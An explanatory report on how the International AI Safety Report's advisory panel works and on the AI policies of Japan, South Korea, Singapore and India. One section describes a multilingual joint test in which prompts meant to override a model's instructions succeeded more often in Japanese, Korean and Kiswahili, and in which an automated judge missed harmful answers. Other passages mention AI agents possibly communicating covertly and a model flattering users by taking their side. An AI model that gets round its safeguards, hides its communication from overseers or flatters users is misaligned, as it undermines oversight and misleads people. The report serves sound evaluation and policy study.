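# Asia-Pacific nominees to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel

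## How the seats were filled and what a nominee can change

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they may cause and how developers and governments can reduce that harm, but it makes no policy recommendations. The project began in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the governments present agreed to support a shared assessment of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Three editions have followed, each published shortly before or at an international summit: the Interim Report in May 2024 (Seoul), the 2025 Report in January 2025 (Paris) and the 2026 Report in February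 2026 (New Delhi). Two shorter Key Updates came out in October and November 2025.

Bengio and a team of writers he appoints produce the text, and the Expert Advisory Panel advises him on it. Governments invited to Bletchley each name one member, as do the UN, the EU and, since the 2025 Report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Besides China, eight Asia-Pacific governments have seats: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and the Philippines.

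### From nomination to final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short set of principles and procedures dated 1 February 2024, sets out the panel's rules. Nomination is the first step, and only governments take part in it. Each can nominate anyone it likes, since the document sets no scientific qualification for members and does not bar civil servants or company executives. Its only provision for turnover is a re-evaluation of the membership after each AI safety summit.

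A secretariat then convenes the panel. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, hosts the secretariat, and staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, work alongside it. Governments set up or designate AI safety institutes to test advanced AI and study its risks. Britain and the United States created theirs at the time of the Bletchley summit, and in Seoul in May 2024 leaders agreed to form a network of institutes that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia.

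The panel must meet at least twice during the development of each report, with Bengio presiding, and its members comment on drafts. In his foreword to the Interim Report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked them for comments that first shaped the scope and later addressed the full draft. The early comments are probably more valuable to a government, since a discussion of scope can settle whether a subject gets a section. Once a full draft exists, a nominee can mostly just correct or qualify it.

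The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording. He and the secretariat must try to bring the panel to consensus, but if the meetings do not produce one, he decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and a member who still disagrees may have a differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

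A nominee has no vote and no veto. The seat's only formal power is the right to a printed dissent. This can influence the text indirectly, because a Chair who wants to show agreement has some reason to change a sentence before a government's nominee objects to it in public. In the UK government's press release announcing the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio said of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing", but the rules published the same day give their nominees a role in reviewing it, not writing it.

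These procedures formally applied only to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and the UK was to review them before any later edition. They seem to have carried over to the 2026 Report. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) was last updated in July 2025, when work on the 2026 Report was under way, and it still linked to the February 2024 document and described the option of noting dissent.

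Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 Report. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society, and the writers took up their feedback "where appropriate" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A nominee's comment on that draft therefore arrived alongside comments from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from about 30 civil society organisations.

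Members also have a duty to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's panel list of 4 July 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*).

### The eight seats

| Country | Interim Report (May 2024) | 2025 Report (January 2025) | 2026 Report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Group | Kitano | Kitano |
| South Korea | Kyoung Mu Lee, Seoul National University | Lee | Lee |
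| Singapore | Denise Wong, Infocomm Media Development Authority | Wong | Wong |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran, Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Ravindran | Ravindran |
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO (the national science agency) | Fox, by then at the University of New South Wales | Liming Zhu, CSIRO's Data61 |
| New Zealand | Gill Jolly, Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment | Jolly | Jolly |
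| Indonesia | Hammam Riza, KORIKA (an AI research and industry body) | Riza | Riza |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot, CirroLytix (a company) | Ligot | Apparently Leandro Angelo Aguirre, National Privacy Commission |

Six of the eight governments kept the same nominee throughout. The nominees' backgrounds vary considerably. Lee and Ravindran are professors, Wong and Jolly work for their governments, and Kitano is the chief technology officer of Sony. Kitano's presence is odd because Bengio decided to exclude private-sector input from the Interim Report, explaining in a closing note that this was to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion evidently did not apply to the panel, where Japan had seated Kitano and the Philippines had seated Ligot.

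Australia and the Philippines changed nominees between the 2025 and 2026 Reports, and the July 2025 list marks both seats as "Awaiting nomination". The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that the department updated in June 2026, identifies Australia's new nominee, Zhu, as the country's representative. The department's *Second key update* (2025) also lists him for the Key Update of November 2025, so Australia had presumably filled the seat by then.

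The Philippine replacement has to be inferred. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the 32 panel members among its 92 authors, but without their countries. Twenty-eight of them also appear on the July 2025 list. The other four are Zhu, Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, and the seats without a continuing member are those of Australia, the Philippines, France and Ireland. Aguirre's name matches that of a Philippine official. *Leandro Angelo Y. Aguirre*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists him as Deputy Commissioner of the National Privacy Commission since February 2018, and the commission describes him as a lawyer and law professor. The match is strong but is not an official announcement, and whether he still held the post in 2026 is unconfirmed.

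The July 2025 list also contains an error in its entry for South Korea. It gives Lee the title of technical adviser to a minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, which belongs to Olubunmi Ajala, the Nigerian nominee. Lee is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University.

The United States had a nominee on the panel in July 2025 but is not listed in the 2026 Report, so the number of nominating countries fell from 30 to 29.

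### Traces of influence

The panel's comments are mostly unpublished, so the differing views are the clearest evidence of what any member wanted changed. The Interim Report contains two, both from Ciarán Seoighe, then Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He noted that the text did acknowledge that the future of AI is open, but said its language could leave the impression that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, to cover regulatory as well as technical remedies, and to discuss human rights assessments before systems are developed and deployed. He considered the lack of that discussion a significant omission.

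None of the eight Asia-Pacific nominees recorded a differing view in the Interim Report, but this is weak evidence that they agreed with it. A nominee may have won the point in an earlier round, decided that a public objection wasn't worth the trouble, or been instructed not to raise one. In the same report, the contributing experts acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 Reports include no section of differing views, but dissent could still appear in footnotes, which the rules also permit.

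Seoighe's requests are a rough test of what a printed dissent achieves, and the result is discouraging. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has a section on the manipulation of public opinion, but no heading in its contents concerns human rights assessments. The 2026 Report then moved away from the requests by narrowing its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaving wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" but did not say who had asked for it.

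The record is thinner still for the other nominees. One of the few accounts of a particular member's input, Ligot's, is in a Philippine article reprinted by the telecommunications magazine SAMENA Trends (2025). The article credits the country's Department of Information and Communications Technology with a "key role" through Ligot, its nominee, and lists three subjects for the Philippine contributions: the effect of automation on jobs in developing economies, the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research and development, and fake content. All three have sections in the 2025 Report, but the article is at most evidence of what Ligot argued for, not that he was responsible for their inclusion. It flatters the department that nominated him, and Bengio had already written in May 2024 that he wanted the next edition to say more about the global "AI Divide". In the 2026 Report, jobs and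 AI-generated content still have their own sections, but the research gap does not.

Authorship is no better as a measure. The 2026 Report lists the panel's members as authors, but a notice on its contributors' page states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the October 2025 Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), used the same wording. The notice protects governments, since nobody can cite a nominee's name as proof that Japan or Indonesia has accepted a finding. It also means that a government cannot reasonably use its nominee's seat on the panel to claim a finding as its own.

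### Routes that bypass the panel

A country's work can reach the text without its nominee, most obviously through citation. The writers may use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, so they can cite a government guideline or a test report from an AI safety institute as evidence if they find it useful. A citation alone does not show that a nominee recommended the work.

A British minister has written or signed a foreword for every edition, and the other government contributing has been the host of the coming summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. The forewords are political statements printed before the scientific content, and readers can't infer from a minister's emphasis what the nominee told the writers.

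Since the 2025 Report, companies and civil society organisations have been able to take part separately, as reviewers. Bengio opened the review to them after a closed process the year before. The reviewers of the 2026 Report included Naver and LG AI Research from South Korea, the Indian industry association NASSCOM, Australia's Gradient Institute and the AI Forum New Zealand. As Chair, Bengio also picks writers and senior advisers himself. Alice Oh of the Korean university KAIST was a senior adviser for the first two editions, a role that did not require a government nomination.

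### The case against the process, and for it

The most developed criticism came three months after the Interim Report, from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held with Oxford researchers. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judged the Interim Report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but they also listed its limits. It dealt only with general-purpose AI and so left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. It examined risks, although many countries care as much or more about benefits. It involved only a few dozen countries, largely high-income ones. The UK had set the procedures unilaterally and had given the Chair full editorial control. The writers worked from published sources and had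 no way to take in classified or proprietary data. Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the paper, had helped to write the Interim Report, and Dennis is on the secretariat's staff list for the 2025 Report.

Pouget and colleagues called such limits "inevitable compromises", for reasons that bear on how much power a nominee should have. They drew a comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate assessment body, which the UK had also cited as an inspiration for its principles. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. That gives every government a stake in the conclusions, but a full assessment usually takes five to seven years, which is too slow for a field that changes within months, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its findings to reach agreement. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended both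 a broad UN process with member states deeply involved and a separate annual report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists, with wider participation than the UK had arranged and a permanent institutional home.

Events since then support them on speed. Three editions and two Key Updates appeared within 21 months, which line-by-line approval would probably not have allowed. But participation did not widen in the way they wanted. The OECD and outside reviewers came in, while the number of nominating countries fell by one and the Chair kept his control over the text. The scope also narrowed further. Bengio wrote in his 2026 foreword that this was partly to complement a new UN scientific panel, whose first report he co-chaired, according to Mila. The narrower scope suits governments that worry mainly about misuse of frontier AI, which is central to the 2026 Report. Pouget and colleagues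 expected many lower-income countries to worry more about being left behind by the technology. A nominee from such a country has a right to comment on a document that is mostly about other things.

Bengio intends the series to continue. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). No list of panel members for a further edition had been found by early December 2026.

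## Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Hiroaki Kitano, Kyoung Mu Lee and Denise Wong appear to have said little publicly about the risks of general-purpose AI, but their governments' positions are better documented. All three governments have AI safety institutes, which test models together. Japan has an AI law without penalties, South Korea has one with fines, and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. The 2026 Report describes work from all three.

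### Japan

Kitano works in robotics and biology as well as AI. An undated OECD profile, *Hiroaki Kitano*, also lists him as founding president of the RoboCup Federation, which runs robot football tournaments, and as a member of the OECD's expert group on AI futures. It is unclear whether he kept his post at Sony through 2026.

Kitano's best-known position on advanced AI is the Nobel Turing Challenge, a call to build by 2050 an AI system that can make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He argues that scientists can read only a small fraction of the literature and test only the hypotheses that look promising, whereas a machine could generate and check far more hypotheses than any laboratory could. Such a system would have to do much of its work unsupervised, so the challenge aims for a kind of autonomy that some developers treat as a warning sign. The 2026 Report compares company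 safety frameworks, and those of Anthropic, Google and Amazon all list automated AI research as a capability that may call for stricter safeguards.

Kitano has also advised Singapore's government. Sony AI (2022) announced that a Singaporean minister had reappointed him to the country's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data for 2022 to 2025. He was therefore already advising Singapore, which had its own nominee on the panel, when Japan named him to it.

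Japan has long preferred voluntary guidelines for companies. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates this "soft-law approach" to January 2022, when the economy ministry released non-binding governance guidelines for businesses. In 2023, while it held the G7 presidency, Japan extended the approach internationally through the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under a reporting framework that followed in 2025, developers publish accounts of how they manage risk.

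The reporting framework is the clearest sign of Japan's influence on the 2026 Report. Bengio and colleagues describe it as the first international framework of its kind and count at least 20 developers that have published reports on how they identify risks, evaluate models and protect data. They also found that these reports vary substantially. No outside body has to audit them, so they are better evidence of what companies are willing to disclose than of how safe their models are.

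In December 2024, a panel of experts called for a law that would let Japan's government obtain developers' cooperation when AI causes a serious problem, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his government to draft one promptly (The Japan Times, 2024). The panel was also concerned that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, according to a Cabinet Office summary of its report. JD Supra's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* reports that the experts wanted new rules only where voluntary measures by businesses were insufficient.

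Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, carries no direct penalties. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* defends this choice, arguing that soft law works in Japan because government and industry cooperate, companies face social accountability, and the government amends binding sector laws when necessary. This is more convincing for Japanese companies than for foreign developers of frontier models, who have less to lose from disapproval in Japan. Developers also have most reason to withhold information in a serious incident, which is the case the experts had in mind. Bengio and colleagues do not include the Act among their examples of new legal requirements, which come from the EU, South Korea and California.

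Japan established its AI safety institute in February 2024. Its first executive director, Akiko Murakami, was also chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan, according to Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024). In September 2024 the institute published one guide to evaluating AI systems and another to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

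### South Korea

Lee is a computer vision researcher who appears to have said little in public about AI safety in either Korean or English. A Korea AI Safety Institute document mentions a proposal to cooperate on a Korean version of the report, but does not indicate whether Lee was involved. Panel members are supposed to promote the report at home, but in South Korea others have done some of this work. *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), from the Korean research institute KDI, describes a May 2026 event that the British Embassy in Seoul hosted and that KDI co-organised with the UK's AI Security Institute.

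South Korea had more visible influence as a host. A Korean minister contributed a foreword to the Interim Report for the Seoul summit in May 2024. At the summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which affirmed the importance of international coordination and led to the network of institutes. South Korea also made the plan for its own institute official at the summit, according to Yoo, Noh and colleagues at the country's Software Policy & Research Institute. The institute is affiliated with the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory, according to SCAI's *Taewhi Lee* (2025), a profile of one of the institute's researchers.

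The summit also produced voluntary commitments, in which sixteen AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The 2026 Report covers the results in a long table. Naver, the Korean internet company, has the only framework in the table from the eight countries covered here. The framework deals with two risks, loss of control and misuse such as help with biochemical weapons. Naver deploys and monitors systems it judges to be low-risk. If it identifies a risk, it either restricts the system to authorised users or holds it back until it has added safeguards, depending on the use. It does not deploy high-risk systems.

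Naver and LG AI Research also reviewed the 2026 Report's draft, so Naver could comment on the description of its own framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies in the same table could do the same. Even so, Bengio and colleagues write in the published text that it is uncertain how effective the frameworks are, that outside checks on compliance remain limited and that an earlier set of voluntary commitments had an uneven record.

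South Korea has gone further than Japan in making duties binding. Its AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, took effect in January 2026. It imposes duties on companies that offer "high-impact" AI in critical sectors and requires them to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. An implementing decree sets the threshold for this duty at 10^26 computing operations used in training.

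Enforcement is mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer, so the Act's effect probably depends on official orders and publicity. Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds based on training compute, like the Act's, may become less useful as developers improve models by using more computing power when the models answer. They list the Act among new legal requirements but consider it too early to assess in detail what such laws will achieve.

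The Korean institute's priorities have moved towards misuse. Its head told a reporter that safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats posed by foundation models to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The 2026 Report covers both, with chapters on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

### Singapore

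Wong is the only one of the three nominees whose job is making AI policy. She told Roy Choudhury (2024), in *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, that she oversaw data and AI governance policy at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's communications and media regulator. She became head of the country's data protection commission on 1 April 2026, according to DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026).

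Wong's public statements are mostly about testing. In an earlier interview, DPEX Network's *PDPC’s Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore’s Data and AI Future*, she called Singapore's work "not perfect, but it's a reference" for developers who want to test their own systems. She also argued a small country with an open market has to take part in international discussions, particularly in AI, where one company may develop a model, another build a product on it and a third test the result. This regulator's view of risk concerns who should check what, and leaves open how likely the gravest harms are.

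The tools she was referring to belong to a programme that began in 2022 with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now runs trials with companies. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples: Changi General Hospital checked how well AI summarised its medical reports, and a Taiwanese recruitment firm tested its screening tool for bias and privacy problems. Both trials tested finished products in particular settings, where a fault can hurt a patient or a job applicant, and would not show whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

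In late 2024, IMDA held a red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to test AI models for cultural blind spots. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural red-teaming exercise to focus on Asia-Pacific. Partner institutes developed a method for finding harms specific to a language or culture, and the results supplied data for new benchmarks.

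Singapore's rules for advanced AI are voluntary. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers subjects from accountability to incident reporting. In January 2026 it added a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under this framework, organisations should mark the points at which a human must approve an action, especially when the stakes are high or the action is irreversible, and test agents before deployment for accuracy, compliance with policy and use of tools, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA plans to keep revising the framework and is preparing accompanying testing guidelines, Marketing-Interactive reported.

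The minister responsible, Josephine Teo, has defended this approach partly by contrasting it with South Korea's. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, Teo (2025) called for a move from reactive regulation to "proactive preparation". She argued that the autonomy of AI agents makes it hard in practice to meet two central requirements of EU and Korean law, transparency and human oversight. Singapore's framework faces the same difficulty, because human approval is among its own main safeguards. But a company that cannot supervise its agents properly may break the law in South Korea, whereas in Singapore it falls short of official advice. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, she added that the government should itself be early to use and test agents, which would at least give officials first-hand knowledge of the problem.

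Singapore influenced the 2026 Report most directly through an April 2025 conference, where AI scientists from several countries produced the Singapore Consensus. This document lists research priorities for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, developing safer systems and keeping control of them once in use. The Report cites it repeatedly, for instance on technical safeguards and the monitoring of models after release.

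Those citations are unsurprising given the overlap in authorship. Bengio is the first-named author of the Consensus, and his co-authors include Stephen Casper, a member of the 2026 Report's writing group, and Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of its senior advisers. Singapore hosted the scientists who write and advise on the report, which helped to produce a document they were likely to use. Wong's comments on the draft may also have mattered, but the citations are not evidence that they did.

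### The network of institutes

The three countries' institutes meet in an international network that launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The other seven members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but did not join the network. Kenya joined although it had not been a party to the statement. The United States was the first chair. After the change of administration in Washington, the chair remained undecided from the Paris summit of February 2025 until July, according to the Korean institute's document. By October the UK was preparing to take over, according to Yoo.

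In late 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. It found no later ones.

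### One joint test in detail

Nine members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, all except the United States, took part in the language half of the second exercise. The network first published the results at the Paris summit in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which named Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

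The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether a second AI model can be trusted to mark the answers. They took 699 English prompts in five categories (privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though for some languages only in part. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using its own software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the runs in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

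A third model, the "judge", marked whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators from the institutes then marked the same answers, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the judge. The main score is the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were relevant and did not enable harm.

The two models did fairly well on average, with mean acceptability rates of 85.1% and 73.7% (Vij and colleagues do not say which model had which rate), and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The serious weakness was in handling attempts to override a model's instructions, where acceptability fell to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Japan's institute found that such attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which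 the content of the answers differed between Korean and English, and in 98 of them the attack had worked only in Korean.

The judge tended to be too lenient. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, the highest figure for any language, and on 6.7% of Korean ones. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 800 Japanese answers. Humans found 111 of them unacceptable, but the judge flagged only 52 of those. It did not flag any answers that humans had found acceptable. A developer who relied on this judge alone would have thought its model considerably safer in Japanese than it was. Across all languages, disagreements arose most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, because the judge often treated the warning as sufficient.

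The human marks also have problems. Annotators could see which model had written an answer and the judge's verdict on it, and Japan's team recommended hiding both in future. The Korean team reported that its four reviewers often disagreed, that one sometimes reversed earlier decisions, and that the judge's output occasionally helped a reviewer to reconsider. If the judge's verdicts swayed the annotators, the true rate of disagreement may be higher than the published one.

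Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. In French, some answers passed only because the model had misunderstood the request, so a model with a poor grasp of a language can look safer than it is. Most of the results also come from a single run. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative and say that the scores were not the main purpose. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026, and the lessons about translation and automated judges are now more useful.

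Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, about control. In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Other members supplied translations, annotations and sometimes new tasks, but worked within a framework the leaders had set. Singapore wrote the annotation guide and the scoring software for the language test. Common tools make results comparable, and somebody has to build them, but an institute that only annotates cannot repeat a test when a new model comes out or decide for itself what counts as harm.

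Japan and South Korea have been gaining that ability. Japan helped to lead the language test and ran models in it. South Korea only translated and annotated in that test, but it ran models in the agent exercise five months later. Other countries had less say. The automated judge in the agent exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network had no Indian institute among its members when it tested Telugu and Hindi.

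## India

Balaraman Ravindran has spoken about AI risk at much greater length than the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean nominees. He heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, and is the founding head of its Centre for Responsible AI. He has also chaired or sat on most of the committees behind India's AI policy, so it is harder to separate his views from his government's than it is for the other countries' nominees.

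### Ravindran's position

Ravindran gives the fullest statement of his views in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a Carnegie India podcast in which Nidhi Singh interviewed him four months after the New Delhi summit. The transcript is machine-generated, so it is a more reliable guide to his general position than to his exact words.

Ravindran thinks conversations with countries that need AI for basic services should not start with existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future. As an example of the approach he opposes, he imagined opening with a 0.0001% chance of catastrophe. In much of the Global South, AI could improve health care, schooling and government services for people who now get poor ones. He would encourage deployment there and work out the necessary safeguards as it proceeds.

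He probably did not mean that number as an estimate, but his argument depends on it. If the chance is one in a million, health care comes first. If it is a few per cent, a country about to build its public services on AI has as much reason as any other to discuss the risk from the start.

Ravindran sees trust as broader than safety. He thinks a system should be safe and people should be able to see that it is. He counts job displacement as a safety issue. He thinks the most neglected risk is AI's effect on human relationships, including emotional dependence and AI-related psychosis. He mentioned a study in which people who had been rude to someone online became less likely to apologise after discussing the incident with an AI model, because the model took their side. He wants researchers to study such effects now, without waiting for others to deal with existential risk.

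### The governance guidelines

India's main policy document on AI is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government released in November 2025. Ravindran had sat on the subcommittee that wrote an earlier draft, published for comment that January. The draft attracted more than 2,500 submissions, which an official described as a sign of strong engagement (Press Information Bureau, 2025). In July, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a second committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the submissions and write the final text. Three of its eleven members, including Ravindran, had served on the subcommittee and were therefore judging objections to their own draft. Most of the committee's members were government officials and advisers.

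The committee advised against a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It wanted India to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, through existing sector regulators such as the central bank for finance. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code already apply to deepfakes that impersonate people, and the data protection act applies to training a model on personal data without consent.

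The committee also found gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act gives online intermediaries immunity for content that other people post, but it probably does not extend to many AI systems that generate content themselves. The law against prenatal sex selection may also need revision, because someone could learn the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that reads medical scans.

For most other risks, the committee relied on voluntary measures. Companies would publish reports on the risks of their systems, certify their own compliance and give users a way to complain. In return, the government could offer them official endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new products with some legal immunity. Regulators might later make some of these measures compulsory.

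The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harms confidentially and without risking penalties, and regulators would use the reports to decide which risks matter most in India. This is a sensible way to learn about fraud, biased decisions and faulty medical tools, which produce many small cases. It is much less useful against a rare and severe event, such as an attack on a power grid, because the first report may arrive after the damage. The committee's instruction that regulators give priority to "real and present harm" has the same weakness.

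Even so, the committee considered advanced AI, listing loss of control among its six categories of risk and warning that AI agents might develop covert ways of communicating with one another. It recommended human approval at critical decision points, and suggested automatic checks and circuit breakers where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading. These safeguards apply where someone uses a system, and the committee did not propose requiring tests of powerful models before their release.

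### The new bodies and the missing institute

Under the committee's plan, an AI Governance Group would set policy across government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the AI safety institute would test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of institutes. Sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers.

The government set up the first two bodies in April 2026 but changed parts of the committee's proposal. It called the first the AI Governance and Economic Group and added the effect of AI on jobs to its tasks. The committee had suggested the government's principal scientific adviser as chair, but the post went to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Nadkarni pointed out in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the government also left out the central bank, the competition authority and other regulators, which the committee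 had wanted as members. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that the group will coordinate policy across those regulators. Their absence is a serious omission because India's approach depends on them to enforce the law.

Ravindran sits on the expert committee, which can only advise. The ministry's secretary chairs it, and the other members are the director of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of three industry associations, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026). The guidelines had also called for experts in law and national security.

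It is unclear whether India's AI safety institute is operating yet. The government announced it in January 2025, in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), as a central hub with universities and companies as spokes. In November 2025 the guidelines called it "recently established". In February 2026 the government's summary of them, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommended creating. In March a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already at work. In July a news agency story about a junior IT minister's answers in parliament on the country's AI programme, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), reported that the institute "is being established".

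These accounts are compatible if the institute is mainly a funding programme. The guidelines describe research that the government already supports on reducing bias, protecting privacy and making models forget particular data. Universities can do such work without a central laboratory. The institute appears to have published no tests of frontier models, and India did not take part in the network's joint testing exercises. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* treated India as still lacking one, which seems right as far as testing advanced models is concerned.

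### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and Ravindran chaired its working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Singh asked him about a criticism she attributed to Western media, that the summit had sidelined safety in favour of access and development. In describing another episode in the same series, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, Carnegie assumes that the summits have moved from existential risk and frontier safety towards economic opportunity.

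Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions had dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. This was a spoken estimate, and he cited no count. It does not answer the critics, mainly because it includes access, the subject they said had displaced safety. A session on cheap computing power for Indian start-ups would raise his percentage and also support their criticism. Carnegie's written summary of the interview makes the claim look stronger by replacing "access" with "trust". Ravindran also conceded part of the critics' point when he said that an exclusive focus on safety might have been counterproductive.

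Trisha Ray raised a different concern in an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She welcomed India's emphasis on benefits for ordinary people but warned that its projects could fail them unless developers designed for safety from the start. Her example was a forecasting system for small farmers, where a confident but wrong forecast could do more harm than a tentative but correct one. Ray accepts Ravindran's priorities but questions whether India has the means to carry them out.

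The working group's first product, the Trusted AI Commons, is meant to supply some of those means. It is a public collection of benchmarks, testing methods and advice for countries with little money or data, where developers often have no suitable way to check a system before they deploy it. Ravindran said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA supported the idea. But governments did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop its own tests, so for now it will only gather and publicise tests made by others. As of June 2026 it had not launched, but the organisers had begun collecting material, India was expected to host it, and the OECD had agreed to direct users of its own collections to it.

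The second product was a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues that a national AI policy should cover, including regulation, training, and access to computing power, and lets each country decide how to address them. Ravindran argued that countries differ too much for one set of rules, and admitted that hardly any of the 22 would have endorsed a prescriptive text. Signing required no government to change anything, so the number of endorsements is weak evidence of agreement on safety.

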